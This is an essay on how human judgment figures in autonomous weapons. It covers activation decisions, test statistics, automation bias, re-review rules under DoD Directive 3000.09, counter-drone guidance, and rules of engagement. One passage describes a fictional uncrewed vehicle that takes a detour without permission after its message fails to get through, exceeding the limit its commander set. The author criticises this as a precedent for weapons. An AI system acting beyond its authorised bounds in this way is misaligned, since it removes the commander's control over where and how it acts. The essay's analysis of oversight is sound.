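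Suppose the munition destroys a tank parked beside a clinic. The senior officials' approval helps to explain why the Army had such a munition. An explanation of why it struck at that place and time would include the person who drew a box with the clinic inside it, what that person knew, and the orders that allowed it. By Davidovic's test, the approval is too far removed from the strike to be the judgment that counts.

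### What to examine when nobody picks the target

In the video setting, an investigator can examine the operator's choice of a particular tank, but in the map setting nobody chose one. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* credits Article 36 with putting human control at the center of the debate by calling for a legal requirement of control over "individual attacks". An autonomous weapon makes it unclear what an individual attack is. Suppose an operator launches four munitions into one box for an hour, and they hit three tanks 20 minutes apart. The munitions carried out three engagements, but nobody decided on any particular one.

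An investigator could still review each engagement and learn whether the software had classified the tank correctly, but that is a fact about the weapon. The human decision was to send four munitions into that box, for that hour, against anything the software classified as a tank. An inquiry into human judgment has to examine this activation decision.

Lundgren and Wood report that the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch share the American definition in substance, and that the government experts in Geneva have agreed on a similar one for lethal systems. Under all these definitions, the last necessary human decision comes before the weapon selects a target. Some attacks may already fit this description. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Homeland Security News Wire reports that it had cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently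 no antenna, and that Ukrainian air defense commanders concluded it had guided itself. If so, whoever launched it made the last human decision.

To judge how well someone made an activation decision, an investigator would need to know what information they had about the area, what alternatives they had (waiting, or using the video setting) and when the weapon would break off. More than one person may also make the decision. If a battalion commander allows the map setting in a sector and an operator draws the box, an investigator has to look at both decisions.

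Some weapons also keep operating after a person activates them. The US Navy has deployed the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships, since 1980. A person normally controls it directly, but when more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator can switch it to an automatic mode. Navy ships have used the gun in the Red Sea against missiles fired by the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen. Horowitz finds human judgment in the command's authorization and in the operator's switch to automatic. The operator also has to decide when to switch back. If the missiles have stopped and a friendly helicopter is approaching, leaving the gun in automatic mode is as serious a decision as turning that mode on. So where people can still recall or switch off a weapon, the period to examine runs from activation until the weapon stops operating, and includes any decision to let it continue. For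 a munition with no radio link, that period ends at launch.

### Three companies with the same weapon

An invented case is the easiest way to test the claim that troops can use the same weapon with very different amounts of judgment. Three companies in the same brigade receive the imaginary munition with identical software. Their operators passed the same course, and the brigade's orders allow the map setting anywhere east of a river.

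In the careful company, the operator and commander study drone footage of the area before each activation and ask the intelligence officer what else moves there. One morning they notice a quarry with two excavators in a corner of the box. They redraw the box to exclude the quarry and shorten the activation from an hour to 20 minutes because the quarry's workers are due to arrive. On another day they decide not to launch.

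In the company that approves requests by habit, a sergeant draws a box around whatever coordinates the brigade sends, and the commander taps "approve". The commander has approved all 40 requests so far, most within seconds, and stopped opening the footage after the first week.

The wide-area company covers its whole sector with one box, 12 kilometers by 10, and sets the longest time the munition allows. When one munition runs low on power, the operator launches another. Nobody looks at the box again, even after the front line moves.

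Suppose each of the three companies destroys six tanks and harms no civilians. No one could tell the companies apart from the approval, which is the same for all three, or from the list of destroyed tanks.

The Army could prevent some of this through design. Six of the ten officials in the Government Accountability Office's survey said their teams had identified risks in using their projects "in an operational environment", KJZZ reported. Engineers could program the munition to refuse any box over four square kilometers or any flight over 30 minutes, and the wide-area company could no longer operate as it does. They could not fix the habitual company's problem this way, because the commander's tap produces the same signal whether or not he has looked at the footage. They could make him scroll through it or type a reason, but he could do both without thinking. Designers can reduce the difference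 between the best and worst use of a weapon but not eliminate it, so reviewers could usefully ask how little thought a trained crew could give to an attack with this weapon without breaking a rule.

Commanders must keep to the approved uses, so the wide-area company may not be using the approved weapon at all. Investigators would discover that breach from the company's launch data, since the approval could not show it.

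On a loose reading of the American standard, however, the attacks by all three companies involved human judgment, because somebody in each company authorized force. Horowitz's discussion of the uncrewed aircraft encourages this reading, since he moves from the commander's judgment to the commander's accountability. But a commander can be fully accountable for an attack to which he gave no thought, and people may blame him for not thinking about it. Horowitz's own definition requires an informed decision. People can be better or worse informed, and the official phrase refers to "levels" of judgment, so the standard makes more sense if judgment comes in degrees.

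The size of the box is a poor measure of how much judgment went into an attack. Horowitz suggests as a rule of thumb that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to imagine autonomous weapons working well without reducing accountability. A box of 120 square kilometers over desert that reconnaissance has just shown to hold only enemy armor might reflect more thought than a small box over a town. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military AI, makes the general point that one can rarely tell from a system alone whether using it is permissible, and that the context and limits of its use usually matter far more.

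Speed is a poor measure too, because after 40 requests the habitual commander might be able to see at a glance that one is sound, as an experienced pilot can decide in seconds. Expertise differs from rubber-stamping in how he would respond to a bad request. An expert who received the box with the quarry would have noticed the excavators and refused. Since all 40 requests he approved were good, we can't tell from his record whether he would have done the same.

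A bad result also doesn't prove that nobody exercised judgment. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of Rangers, an elite US Army infantry force, in the Afghan mountains in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorized them to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. He had weighed all the information he had and was still wrong. An investigator who looked only at results would blame him and overlook the habitual commander, who weighs nothing but has been lucky so far.

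### Tracking and tracing

Asking what the habitual commander would have done with a bad request comes close to the philosophical account of control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven 2018), which proposes two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires a system to be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires a design that makes it possible to trace the outcome of the system's operation to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who has a proper technical and moral understanding of the system.

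Both conditions are about what a system makes possible, so reviewers can check much of each before fielding. For tracking, they can test whether the munition tells tanks from excavators and breaks off if a civilian convoy drives into the box. They can also check that the screen lets a commander mark a village as off limits. They can't check its response to the reasons a commander will have years later, such as a ceasefire that starts at noon or refugees under a bridge. After launch on the map setting, the munition responds only to what its software can recognize, so it can respond to those reasons only if someone accounts for them when drawing the box and setting the clock. How well it tracks human reasons in a given attack therefore depends partly on how carefully someone activated it.

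To assess tracing, reviewers can confirm that the munition records who launched it, that only trained operators can log in and that the course explains how the software fails. An investigator could then trace each of the habitual company's attacks to its commander, but the log wouldn't show whether he understood what he was approving. To find that out, the investigator would need to know what the commander had looked at and probably to question him.

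So a weapon could meet both conditions, as far as reviewers can check, and the habitual company could still use it. Officials therefore could not treat a design that meets the conditions as evidence of judgment in an attack. This does not refute Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who claim only that the conditions are necessary.

### Command in place of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, would replace the word "control" with "command". They argue that constant supervision defeats the purpose of autonomy, slows decisions and gives the enemy a radio link to attack. Their model is mission command, which armed forces already use. A commander states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues would treat machines as subordinates of this kind, with authority to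 act within "certified and bounded" limits. S. K. Devitt had used the phrase "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a different idea, instructions that people fix in advance for an autonomous system, inspired by the directives patients write about their future medical care.

Their worked example is a fictional rescue, not a strike. An uncrewed vehicle that engineers certified months earlier has to carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander compares three routes, chooses one with partial cover, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and orders it to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour without permission. The commander learns of this partway through and approves it.

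Engineers certified the vehicle before the battle, and the commander separately exercised judgment in comparing the routes and setting the 5 percent limit. That supports focusing the examination on the activation decision, and an order this specific would be a good record of it.

The detour is a bad precedent for weapons, though. Hepworth and colleagues present it as the kind of initiative a commander would expect from a human subordinate, and taking a few extra minutes may be reasonable if it gets a casualty to surgery unseen. But if the imaginary munition followed a tank 300 meters outside its box because the commander's purpose was to destroy tanks, it would use force in a place nobody had approved, and the commander could not supply the missing judgment by agreeing afterwards. Under the 2023 US criteria, the munition would have to break off or get an operator's input instead. Armed forces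 could adopt the language of command for weapons and keep that rule, but they would have to give up the freedom that makes the rescue example attractive.

### Who makes the argument

None of these writers combines the four steps, though Horowitz, who defends the policy, comes close. He holds that reviewers check whether troops could use a weapon properly, and that commanders and operators exercise judgment in each mission. It follows that the review does not show whether they exercised that judgment, but he does not draw this conclusion. He wants to persuade the armed services that the reviews are not a great burden and that the policy does not require a human in the loop.

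Among the critics, Davidovic comes closest to this argument, and her reply to people who think judgment in development and testing is enough could be used here almost unchanged. But her main argument is about agents that sort and interpret battlefield data before a person sees it. She compares the person at the end of the process to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer withheld a video that proves his alibi. However carefully the prosecutor read the file, the charge was wrong because of what the officer left out. Her argument is that the capacity for judgment is missing, whereas the four steps apply even where it is present, as in the careful company. Davidovic accepts that human judgment can reduce some of the safety risks of target recognition in one-way weapons, which include the imaginary munition.

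Other critics could accept the four steps but make different arguments. *A human touch* (2016), a book chapter on the 2012 version of the directive, predicts that faster technology and the pursuit of military advantage will eventually make the American standard "ineffective and irrelevant". Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic complained that nobody had defined an appropriate level of judgment. Ramos writes that "AI computes; it does not judge" and argues that machines cannot replace human judgment in close ground combat, though they might do well at sea or at high altitude.

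### What approval is still evidence for

Defenders of the reviews can argue that approval, though not proof of judgment, is evidence of it. If trained crews turned down most bad targets in realistic trials, crews in the field will probably turn down many of them too. Refusals are also informative. If the officials reject the munition because its screen doesn't show what else is in the box, they prevent attacks in which the operator could not have judged properly.

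The forecast is the same for all three companies, so it cannot show which of them is approving by habit. Even as an average, it is reliable only to the extent that the crews, targets and pressures in the trials resemble the ones that units face in war.

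## How far a test record carries over to operators in the field

Operational tests, the last stage of testing, come closest to war. In the earlier developmental tests, engineers check whether a weapon meets its specifications, and they often operate it themselves. In operational tests, soldiers who have taken the training course use the weapon on realistic missions, and evaluators record what both the soldiers and the weapon do.

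The Department of Defense requires both stages for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those that skip the senior review, however it buys them. The weapons have to work against "adaptive adversaries", so testers need people to play an enemy who uses decoys and jamming and tries something else when these fail. Testers must also look for behavior that nobody predicted.

### What testers can learn from trained crews

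Suppose the Army takes the imaginary loitering munition to a desert range with five crews from an ordinary brigade. The range holds tanks, plywood decoys, tracked excavators and a few remote-controlled trucks. The evaluators know where everything is, but investigators of a real attack seldom do.

The department wants interfaces to show which actions the operator has to perform and which the weapon will perform. To check this, evaluators could pause a test mission at random moments, ask the operator what the munition will do next, and compare the answer with the munition's data log. If operators using the map setting repeatedly said, wrongly, that they could call the munition back after launch, the Army would have found a dangerous misunderstanding before using the weapon in war.

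Evaluators can also measure how decision time affects accuracy. For example, crews might spot a hidden excavator nearly every time when they have 60 seconds to study the imagery, but only half the time when they have 15. The Army would then know that under a procedure allowing 15 seconds, even a conscientious operator can't judge reliably.

Whether an operator can stop an attack also depends on seconds. On the video setting, an evaluator could wait until the operator has selected the tank, then drive a truck up to it. If the operator needs five seconds to notice the truck and two to react, and the radio link adds one, then a truck that appears ten seconds before impact survives and one that appears seven seconds before impact does not. With some weapons, the operator's last chance to intervene comes earlier. Just Security reports that operators largely piloted early versions of the Switchblade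 600, an American loitering munition, and gave up control only at the final dive, so a test would need to establish how long the dive lasts. On the map setting, the imaginary munition has no radio link, so evaluators would test whether crews refuse unsuitable boxes and whether the munition breaks off by itself.

Results like these carry over to the field fairly well because they show the limits of what crews can do. If rested crews on a range can't stop the munition in under eight seconds, tired crews under fire almost certainly can't either. A bad result is therefore close to conclusive, and the officials should act on it. Testers can also compare two screen designs by giving each to half the crews. The design that does better on the range will probably do better in combat too, even if the error rates change.

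Good results are harder to interpret. They show that these crews could exercise judgment with this equipment during those weeks.

### How many trials it takes

Suppose each of the five crews flies 20 missions, every mission has something in the box that should make the crew refuse or redraw the box, and the crews catch it all 100 times. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate could still be higher.

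But crews that miss 3 percent of such problems could also produce a perfect record over 100 missions. If the missions are independent, the chance of this is 0.97 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 4.8 percent. By convention, statisticians rule out only failure rates that would produce such a good record less than 5 percent of the time. A perfect record therefore rules out a failure rate of 3 percent but not 2 percent, which would produce the same record about 13 percent of the time.

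After *n* trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, testers need 299 trials without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05 and 0.99²⁹⁸ is just over it.

| Independent trials, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
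|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The bound is the highest failure rate that the test has not excluded, and the true rate may be much lower or even zero. If an army later launched 2,000 munitions into boxes that each contained a reason not to attack, a 3 percent failure rate would mean about 60 attacks that should not have happened. A single failure in testing also means that testers need many more trials, 473 in total with no second failure, to show that the rate is below 1 percent.

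The hundred missions provide less evidence than they seem to if they aren't independent. Crews differ, and a crew that has learned to look for excavators will probably find them every time. In the extreme case, each crew either always catches the problem or always misses it. Then 20 missions by the same crew provide no more information than one, and the test amounts to five observations, one for each crew. The table's top row applies, and as many as 45 percent of the Army's crews could be ones that would always miss the problem. Real crews would fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence, so testing 50 crews twice each is better than testing five crews 20 times each.

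Dividing the record by conditions weakens it in the same way. If the testers flew 25 of the missions at night, then judging by those missions alone, the failure rate at night could be as high as 11 percent.

Testers can collect more data on the software than on the people who operate it. The Department of Defense wants them to check changes to a weapon with automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible, and a computer can show the target classifier thousands of images overnight. Soldiers take hours to fly a mission, need sleep and get better with practice. Senior officials could therefore review a weapon with a very large record of what the machine does and a small one of what people do with it. Combining the two into a single reliability figure would hide the difference.

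### When the field differs from the range

All these numbers are based on the assumption that the test missions are a fair sample of wartime missions. Testers can correct for some differences. Suppose crews fail on 2 percent of day missions and 10 percent of night missions. If a fifth of the test missions took place at night, the overall failure rate is 3.6 percent. A unit that flies 70 percent of its missions at night should expect a rate of 7.6 percent. Anyone can work that out if the testers recorded day and night results separately, but not if the report contains only an overall grade.

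The difference in crews' attention between the range and the field is much harder to correct for. Crews on a range know that evaluators are watching them, and they expect tricks, particularly if every mission contains one. A commander who approves requests by habit in the field would probably do well in such a test, because he would look at the footage.

Testers could make the trials more realistic by hiding a problem in only one mission out of 40 and not telling the crews which. But they would then need 11,960 missions to give the crews 299 problems to catch, and no army is likely to pay for that. A test that closely resembles routine operations will therefore struggle to show that errors are very rare.

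Having the same organization test and use weapons is one way to narrow the gap. According to National Law Review, a new Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare is the body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment of autonomous systems. A Senate Armed Services Committee bill would give operational test authority to a proposed command for robotic and autonomous systems. Testers who also deploy the weapons should understand field conditions and could apply what they learn there to the next trial. But they would also be judging weapons that their own organization wants to use, which is a reason to keep someone outside it, such as the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in charge of the standards.

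### Experiments on trusting the machine

Researchers have tried to measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an early experiment that is the best-known large one in a military setting. It asked 9,016 adults from the general public, about 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's.

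Each participant began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether the answer was right. In each of the ten test rounds that followed, the participant had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or completely obscured. In most rounds, the participant then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether the adviser was "still undergoing testing" or had already had extensive testing and training. The participant could then keep the first answer or change it.

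Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. The rate was higher when the adviser disagreed with them, since people have little reason to change an answer the adviser has just confirmed. If the researchers made half the recommendations wrong, the adviser disagreed with participants in about half the rounds, however skilled the participants were. In that case, participants gave way in about 45 percent of disagreements, even though the adviser was no more accurate than chance.

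Horowitz and Kahn focused on how knowledge of AI affects people's reliance on it. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index, and found that the estimated probability of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20 percent for people at the bottom of the index, 25 percent in the middle and 16 percent at the top. They interpret this as a beginner's overconfidence that fades as people learn more. The estimate for the top rests on few people, though, since only 25 participants got both knowledge questions completely right.

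Two smaller results matter more for weapon reviews. People changed their answers on the AI's advice about 3.5 percentage points more often when the images were harder, which left them less to check the advice against. They did so about 1.7 points more often when the AI was described as extensively tested and trained. The second effect is small, but it suggests that the good test record officials use to justify fielding a weapon might also make operators a little less inclined to question it.

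How far this applies to soldiers is open to dispute. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable substitute, because fairly low-ranking personnel identify aircraft with decision aids and there is no reason to expect them to do it differently. Their own data cast some doubt on this. During practice, participants got an average of 2.65 out of five right, when guessing would give 2.5. Since they could hardly do the task, it made sense for them to rely on advice. A trained operator who can identify aircraft has more reason to trust their own judgment, and participants who did better during practice were less likely to change their answers.

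In other ways the experiment may overestimate operators' judgment in the field. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. With the video setting of the imaginary munition, the software could mark a tank on the screen before the operator has formed a view, and the operator may then never form an independent one. Participants also received only ten recommendations, too few to get used to advice that is nearly always right.

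The count of changed answers is also an imperfect measure of automation bias, which means relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants, because it includes people who sensibly accepted correct advice. The count is also weak evidence about machines in particular, since participants who believed the adviser was well tested changed their answers more often for a human analyst than for an AI. A crew that approves whatever coordinates the brigade sends may be deferring to the brigade's staff as much as to any software.

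Real cases show that training doesn't remove the problem. Horowitz and Kahn point to two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot, an American air defense missile system, contributed to three deaths. Its automated tracking and its system for telling friendly aircraft from enemies had failed, and established practice favored the automatic settings. But we can't estimate from two accidents how often trained crews accept a wrong identification, because nobody counted the times they rejected one.

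Surveys about military AI can't supply that figure either. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use of military AI in every country. But the survey measured what people find acceptable, and someone who strongly objects to machines making lethal decisions might still accept a machine's identification late at night. In their review of earlier research, Jungherr and colleagues warn that time pressure and complexity may make human oversight "more formal than meaningful in practice".

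The Army could measure automation bias in its own operators, using its own weapon, by planting wrong identifications among the correct ones and counting how many the crews accepted. It could also see whether the acceptance rate rose at night, late in a shift or after a long run of correct cues. The results would give the senior officials a much better basis for deciding whether operators can exercise judgment over the weapon, but the officials still would not know how closely operators look at the screen in a real war.

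### When an approval stops applying

Test results also go out of date. The Department of Defense requires a new senior review, before formal development and again before fielding, for a version of an approved weapon that differs substantially from the original in any of these:

- its algorithms;
- the missions the department intends it for;
- the environments in which it is supposed to operate;
- the targets it is supposed to attack;
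- the countermeasures that the department expects from an enemy.

The difference has to be large enough to take the weapon "outside the scope of what was previously approved". Fixing a bug in the imaginary munition's map display would not do that, but moving the munition from the desert to a city almost certainly would, even if its software stayed the same.

The list of changes that require a new senior review doesn't include changes in operators, their training or their interface. Suppose the Army cuts the operator course from three weeks to four days, redesigns the screen, or gives the munition to reservists who last used it two years ago. If the algorithms, missions, environments, targets and expected countermeasures stay the same, none of these changes requires a new senior review, even though the officials relied on training and the interface to conclude that crews could exercise judgment.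 The military departments would still have to certify that operators are properly trained, and monitoring should pick up changes in use, but neither requires the three officials to review the weapon again.

The policy refers to "modified versions" and "variants" of approved weapons, so it is also unclear whether a weapon needs a new review when only the enemy changes. If the enemy starts covering its tanks with foam panels that make them look like buses, the munition is the same, but its tests did not cover tanks disguised this way. On a strict reading, the Army would not need a new review until it modified the weapon, while on a looser reading the new countermeasure would be enough to require one. Either way, commanders must keep to what the tests and the approval covered, so one who knew about the panels could not keep using the munition as before.

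For smaller changes, the department requires more testing but not a new senior review. Testers must check that a software change has not weakened the weapon's critical safety features, and look for any new operating states it creates, such as a search mode the weapon didn't have before. Each new state needs its own tests. If a change affects how the weapon moves from one state to another, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation may order new operational tests of the whole system.

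Someone has to notice the change before any of this happens. The military department that owns the weapon must arrange to monitor changes in its design and operating environment, in coordination with the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Director sets standards for the data that programs collect after fielding, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, the Pentagon's senior official for AI, monitors the AI in weapons. All of them depend on information from units, because only the crews are likely to know about some changes, such as the map setting becoming the usual choice in towns.

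The directive does not name an official who decides whether a change is substantial. The department's working group on autonomous weapons can advise whether a weapon needs a senior review, but it does so when a military department or other component asks. That component may want the new version quickly and stand to lose months if a review is required. It would be safer if the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who sees the test data, could refer a weapon back to the senior officials without a request.

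MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in effect since 8 September 2026, that requires software teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. These records could help a reviewer identify what engineers changed between two versions of a weapon, but not changes in the battlefield or in how crews use the weapon.

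### Reusing tests for counter-drone weapons

Defense Secretary Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of 28 September 2026 raises the question of whether old test data still apply for a whole class of weapons. Some of these weapons have autonomous modes because drones can arrive in larger numbers than a crew can handle. Many would fall under the exemption for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks by equipment, so the three senior officials would never review them. For those weapons, the main checks are the ordinary safety, legal and test approvals.

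If another service, command or federal agency has already cleared a component, configuration, use or test result, the memorandum requires approvers to use the existing documents to speed up decisions for commanders who face the same threat, ExecutiveGov reported. This requirement adds to the ban on repeating a safety review when nothing material has changed. Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organization, will keep the technical data, common hazard assessments and threat intelligence for these reviews, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026).

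There is a sound statistical case for pooling test records. If the Army and the Navy each ran 150 trials of the same interceptor under the same conditions and had no failures, neither record alone could rule out a 1 percent failure rate, but the combined 300 trials could. A shared archive might also show patterns that a single service would miss, and one office that receives threat intelligence from everywhere is more likely to notice new enemy tactics.

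Pooling works only if the trials are alike. An interceptor's perfect record in the desert does not establish how it performs beside an airport, where birds, airliners and hobby drones are also flying. A reviewer could still call both uses "base defense" and find no material change. The word "configuration" also naturally refers to equipment, so a reviewer might overlook a change of crews, as could happen under the directive's list.

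The department's press release, reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, also provides for interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing supports a low or manageable risk. That is sensible if approvers ask how many trials support a finding of low risk. After 20 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 14 percent. ExecutiveGov notes that the counter-drone task force adopted standard testing guidelines in March 2026, which should at least make results from different places easier to compare.

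Officials have an incentive to approve requests. They must treat delay as an operational risk, and anyone who refuses a request must give the task force written reasons. The press release mentions no similar duty to explain an approval. If an approver does nothing for 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office. The memorandum generally allows ten days for a legal review, which is enough time for lawyers to read a test report closely but hardly enough to order new trials to fill a gap in it.

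Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the guidance, dated 5 November, that changes who handles the legal work. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the earlier text gave a deputy general counsel a role in coordinating legal support and fielding reviews for unmanned systems. The new copy removes that official and the line about help with fielding reviews, and has components send completed legal reviews to the department's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. A footnote describes the update as the removal of those references, which suggests that the rules on reuse and the ten-day target still stand. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change. As a result, the lawyer closest to the reviews may work for the organization whose job is to get counter-drone weapons into use quickly.

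One of the memorandum's principles, as ExecutiveGov summarizes it, is that buying, testing or delivering a system doesn't count as success unless operators can use it lawfully and safely, which takes the right people, permissions and training. An episode earlier in the year shows why. *Defending the Homeland*, an opinion column in The Cipher Brief, recounts how US border officers at Fort Bliss, an Army base in Texas, used a laser weapon on loan from the Pentagon in February 2026 to shoot down metallic party balloons they had mistaken for drug cartel drones. The laser evidently worked, but no number of successful trials against real drones would have helped the officers identify what they were aiming at.

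The memorandum does not change the rules on operational use. *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), sets the same limit. It gives one manager authority over drone and counter-drone programs across the services, but that authority "does not extend to the operational employment of military forces". A base commander may therefore receive an interceptor sooner, based on trials that another service ran elsewhere, but the commander and crew still decide whether to fire it, under the same rules as before.

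## What commanders and rules of engagement settle after fielding

Once a base has its new interceptor, the commander decides how the crew will run it. Those decisions can change how much a person contributes to each launch, even though the approved weapon stays the same.

### Settings that orders can change

Many air defense weapons have more than one operating mode. In one, the software finds and classifies targets, then waits for an operator to approve each launch. In another, it launches by itself unless an operator cancels. The commander chooses the mode or authorizes a crew member to choose it.

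American and allied forces also set a weapons control status, which governs what crews may do about aircraft and missiles they haven't identified:

- under weapons hold, crews may fire only in self-defense or on a formal order;
- under weapons tight, they may fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile;
- under weapons free, they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly.

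An aircraft that nobody can identify is therefore fairly safe from a battery on weapons tight but at risk from the same battery on weapons free. Commanders can also set a different status for each kind of target, such as free for drones and tight for aircraft. The three definitions depend on someone identifying the target. If the software does this, "positively identified as hostile" may mean only that an object's flight path fits a stored profile.

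Engagement authority is the power to order a particular shot. A headquarters can keep that power or pass it down to a battery or a single operator. Headquarters staff usually see more of the airspace, but asking them takes time.

Rules of engagement can also narrow what a weapon may attack, and where and for how long. A commander could limit the imaginary loitering munition to boxes a quarter of the largest size its software accepts, or let it attack tanks but not trucks. Commanders also decide how many operators are on shift, how many weapons each one watches and how long they go without sleep. An order on any of these can affect human judgment without mentioning it.

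### Sixty seconds or five

A hypothetical battery guards an airfield against cruise missiles flying at 250 meters per second. Its software classifies an incoming missile by the time it is 22.5 kilometers away, and the commander wants to destroy missiles at least 5 kilometers from the runway. An interceptor that averages 500 meters per second needs ten seconds to fly that far. The missile covers 2.5 kilometers in the meantime, so the battery has to launch before the missile comes within 7.5 kilometers. The missile takes 60 seconds to fly the 15 kilometers between classification and that point.

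On an ordinary day, friendly planes are taking off and landing, and the commander wants the crew to be cautious. When intelligence officers warn of a mass attack, the commander closes the runway and issues different orders.

| Setting | Ordinary orders | Raid orders |
|---|---|---|
| Operating mode | Operator approves each launch | Battery launches unless the operator cancels |
| Weapons control status | Tight | Free |
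| Targets the crew may engage on its own authority | Missiles | Missiles and drones |
| Area | Northern approach only | All directions |
| Operators on shift | Two | One |
| Time to decide about a single missile | Up to 60 seconds | 5 seconds |

There is a good reason for the raid orders, which is that a fast launch leaves time for a second shot. If the battery launches five seconds after classification, the interceptor meets the missile about 28 seconds later, some 14 kilometers out. If it misses, the crew has almost 27 seconds to launch another. If each interceptor hits four times out of five, and one miss doesn't make the next more likely, a single shot lets through one missile in five and two shots let through one in 25. An operator who uses the full 60 seconds has no time for a second shot.

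But the second shot doesn't require a limit as short as five seconds. If the operator took 35 seconds, the first interceptor would meet the missile about 53 seconds after classification, leaving nearly seven seconds to notice a miss and launch again. The commander might still have reason to choose five seconds, for instance if the battery can guide only a few interceptors at once and must start early against a large raid.

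Operators can also end up with five seconds even if nobody changes the mode. If 12 missiles arrive together under the ordinary orders while one of the two operators is away, the other has 60 seconds for all 12, or five seconds each. The ordinary orders also require the crew to ask headquarters before shooting at a drone, which takes time. If the call takes 40 seconds and the drone is close enough to leave the crew 60, the operator has 20 seconds to decide whether to ask.

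Testers might have tried the battery in both modes, and officials might have approved both. The three senior officials probably would not have reviewed it, because of the exemption for base defense. Either way, the commander can switch from one set of orders to the other in an afternoon without seeking new approval for the battery.

### What the directive requires of commanders and operators

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers the use of weapons as well as their design. It requires everyone who authorizes, directs or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to take "appropriate care" and obey the law of war, treaties, safety rules and their rules of engagement. Combatant commanders have the same duty and must also use a weapon only in ways its tests and approval covered.

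The rule on design requires designers to let people exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, while the rule on use requires the people using the weapons to take appropriate care. The paragraph on combatant commanders doesn't mention human judgment, but it requires them to use AI in keeping with the department's ethical principles, which call for both judgment and care. So a commander whose battery uses an AI classifier has an explicit duty to exercise judgment, while a commander with an older automatic gun has only the duty to take care.

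The difference between "care" and "judgment" may be small in practice, since it is hard to launch a missile carefully without thinking about what it will hit. But an operator under the raid orders could be alert and well trained, obey every rule and still have only five seconds to decide. The commander cannot tell from either word whether five seconds is enough.

The directive does not require commanders or operators to record or report how they met these duties. It requires paperwork mainly when a weapon is exempt from senior review or a commander wants to go beyond the exemption. The airfield's commander stays within the battery's approval under both sets of orders and so has nothing to file.

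The military collects data on fielded weapons, mainly to notice changes that call for more tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who sets the standards for collecting it, could probably ask programs to include the operating mode and the time each operator took, because the directive does not define "system data" narrowly. But the director's office may not have enough staff for the extra work. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

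Other rules require units to report certain incidents, such as suspected violations of the law of war. Harm or an allegation prompts these reports, so they don't cover ordinary launches that go well.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two accidents in the Iraq war show how much can depend on orders and deployment after a weapon is approved. American Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at aircraft and at other missiles, shot down a British jet in March 2003 and an American one in April. The Defense Department first issued its policy on autonomy in weapons in 2012, so neither accident tests that policy.

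The British aircraft, a Tornado, was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their radar screen for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. It appeared to be coming straight at them. The battery's electronic query to the aircraft got no answer, and the crew launched. Both men aboard the Tornado died.

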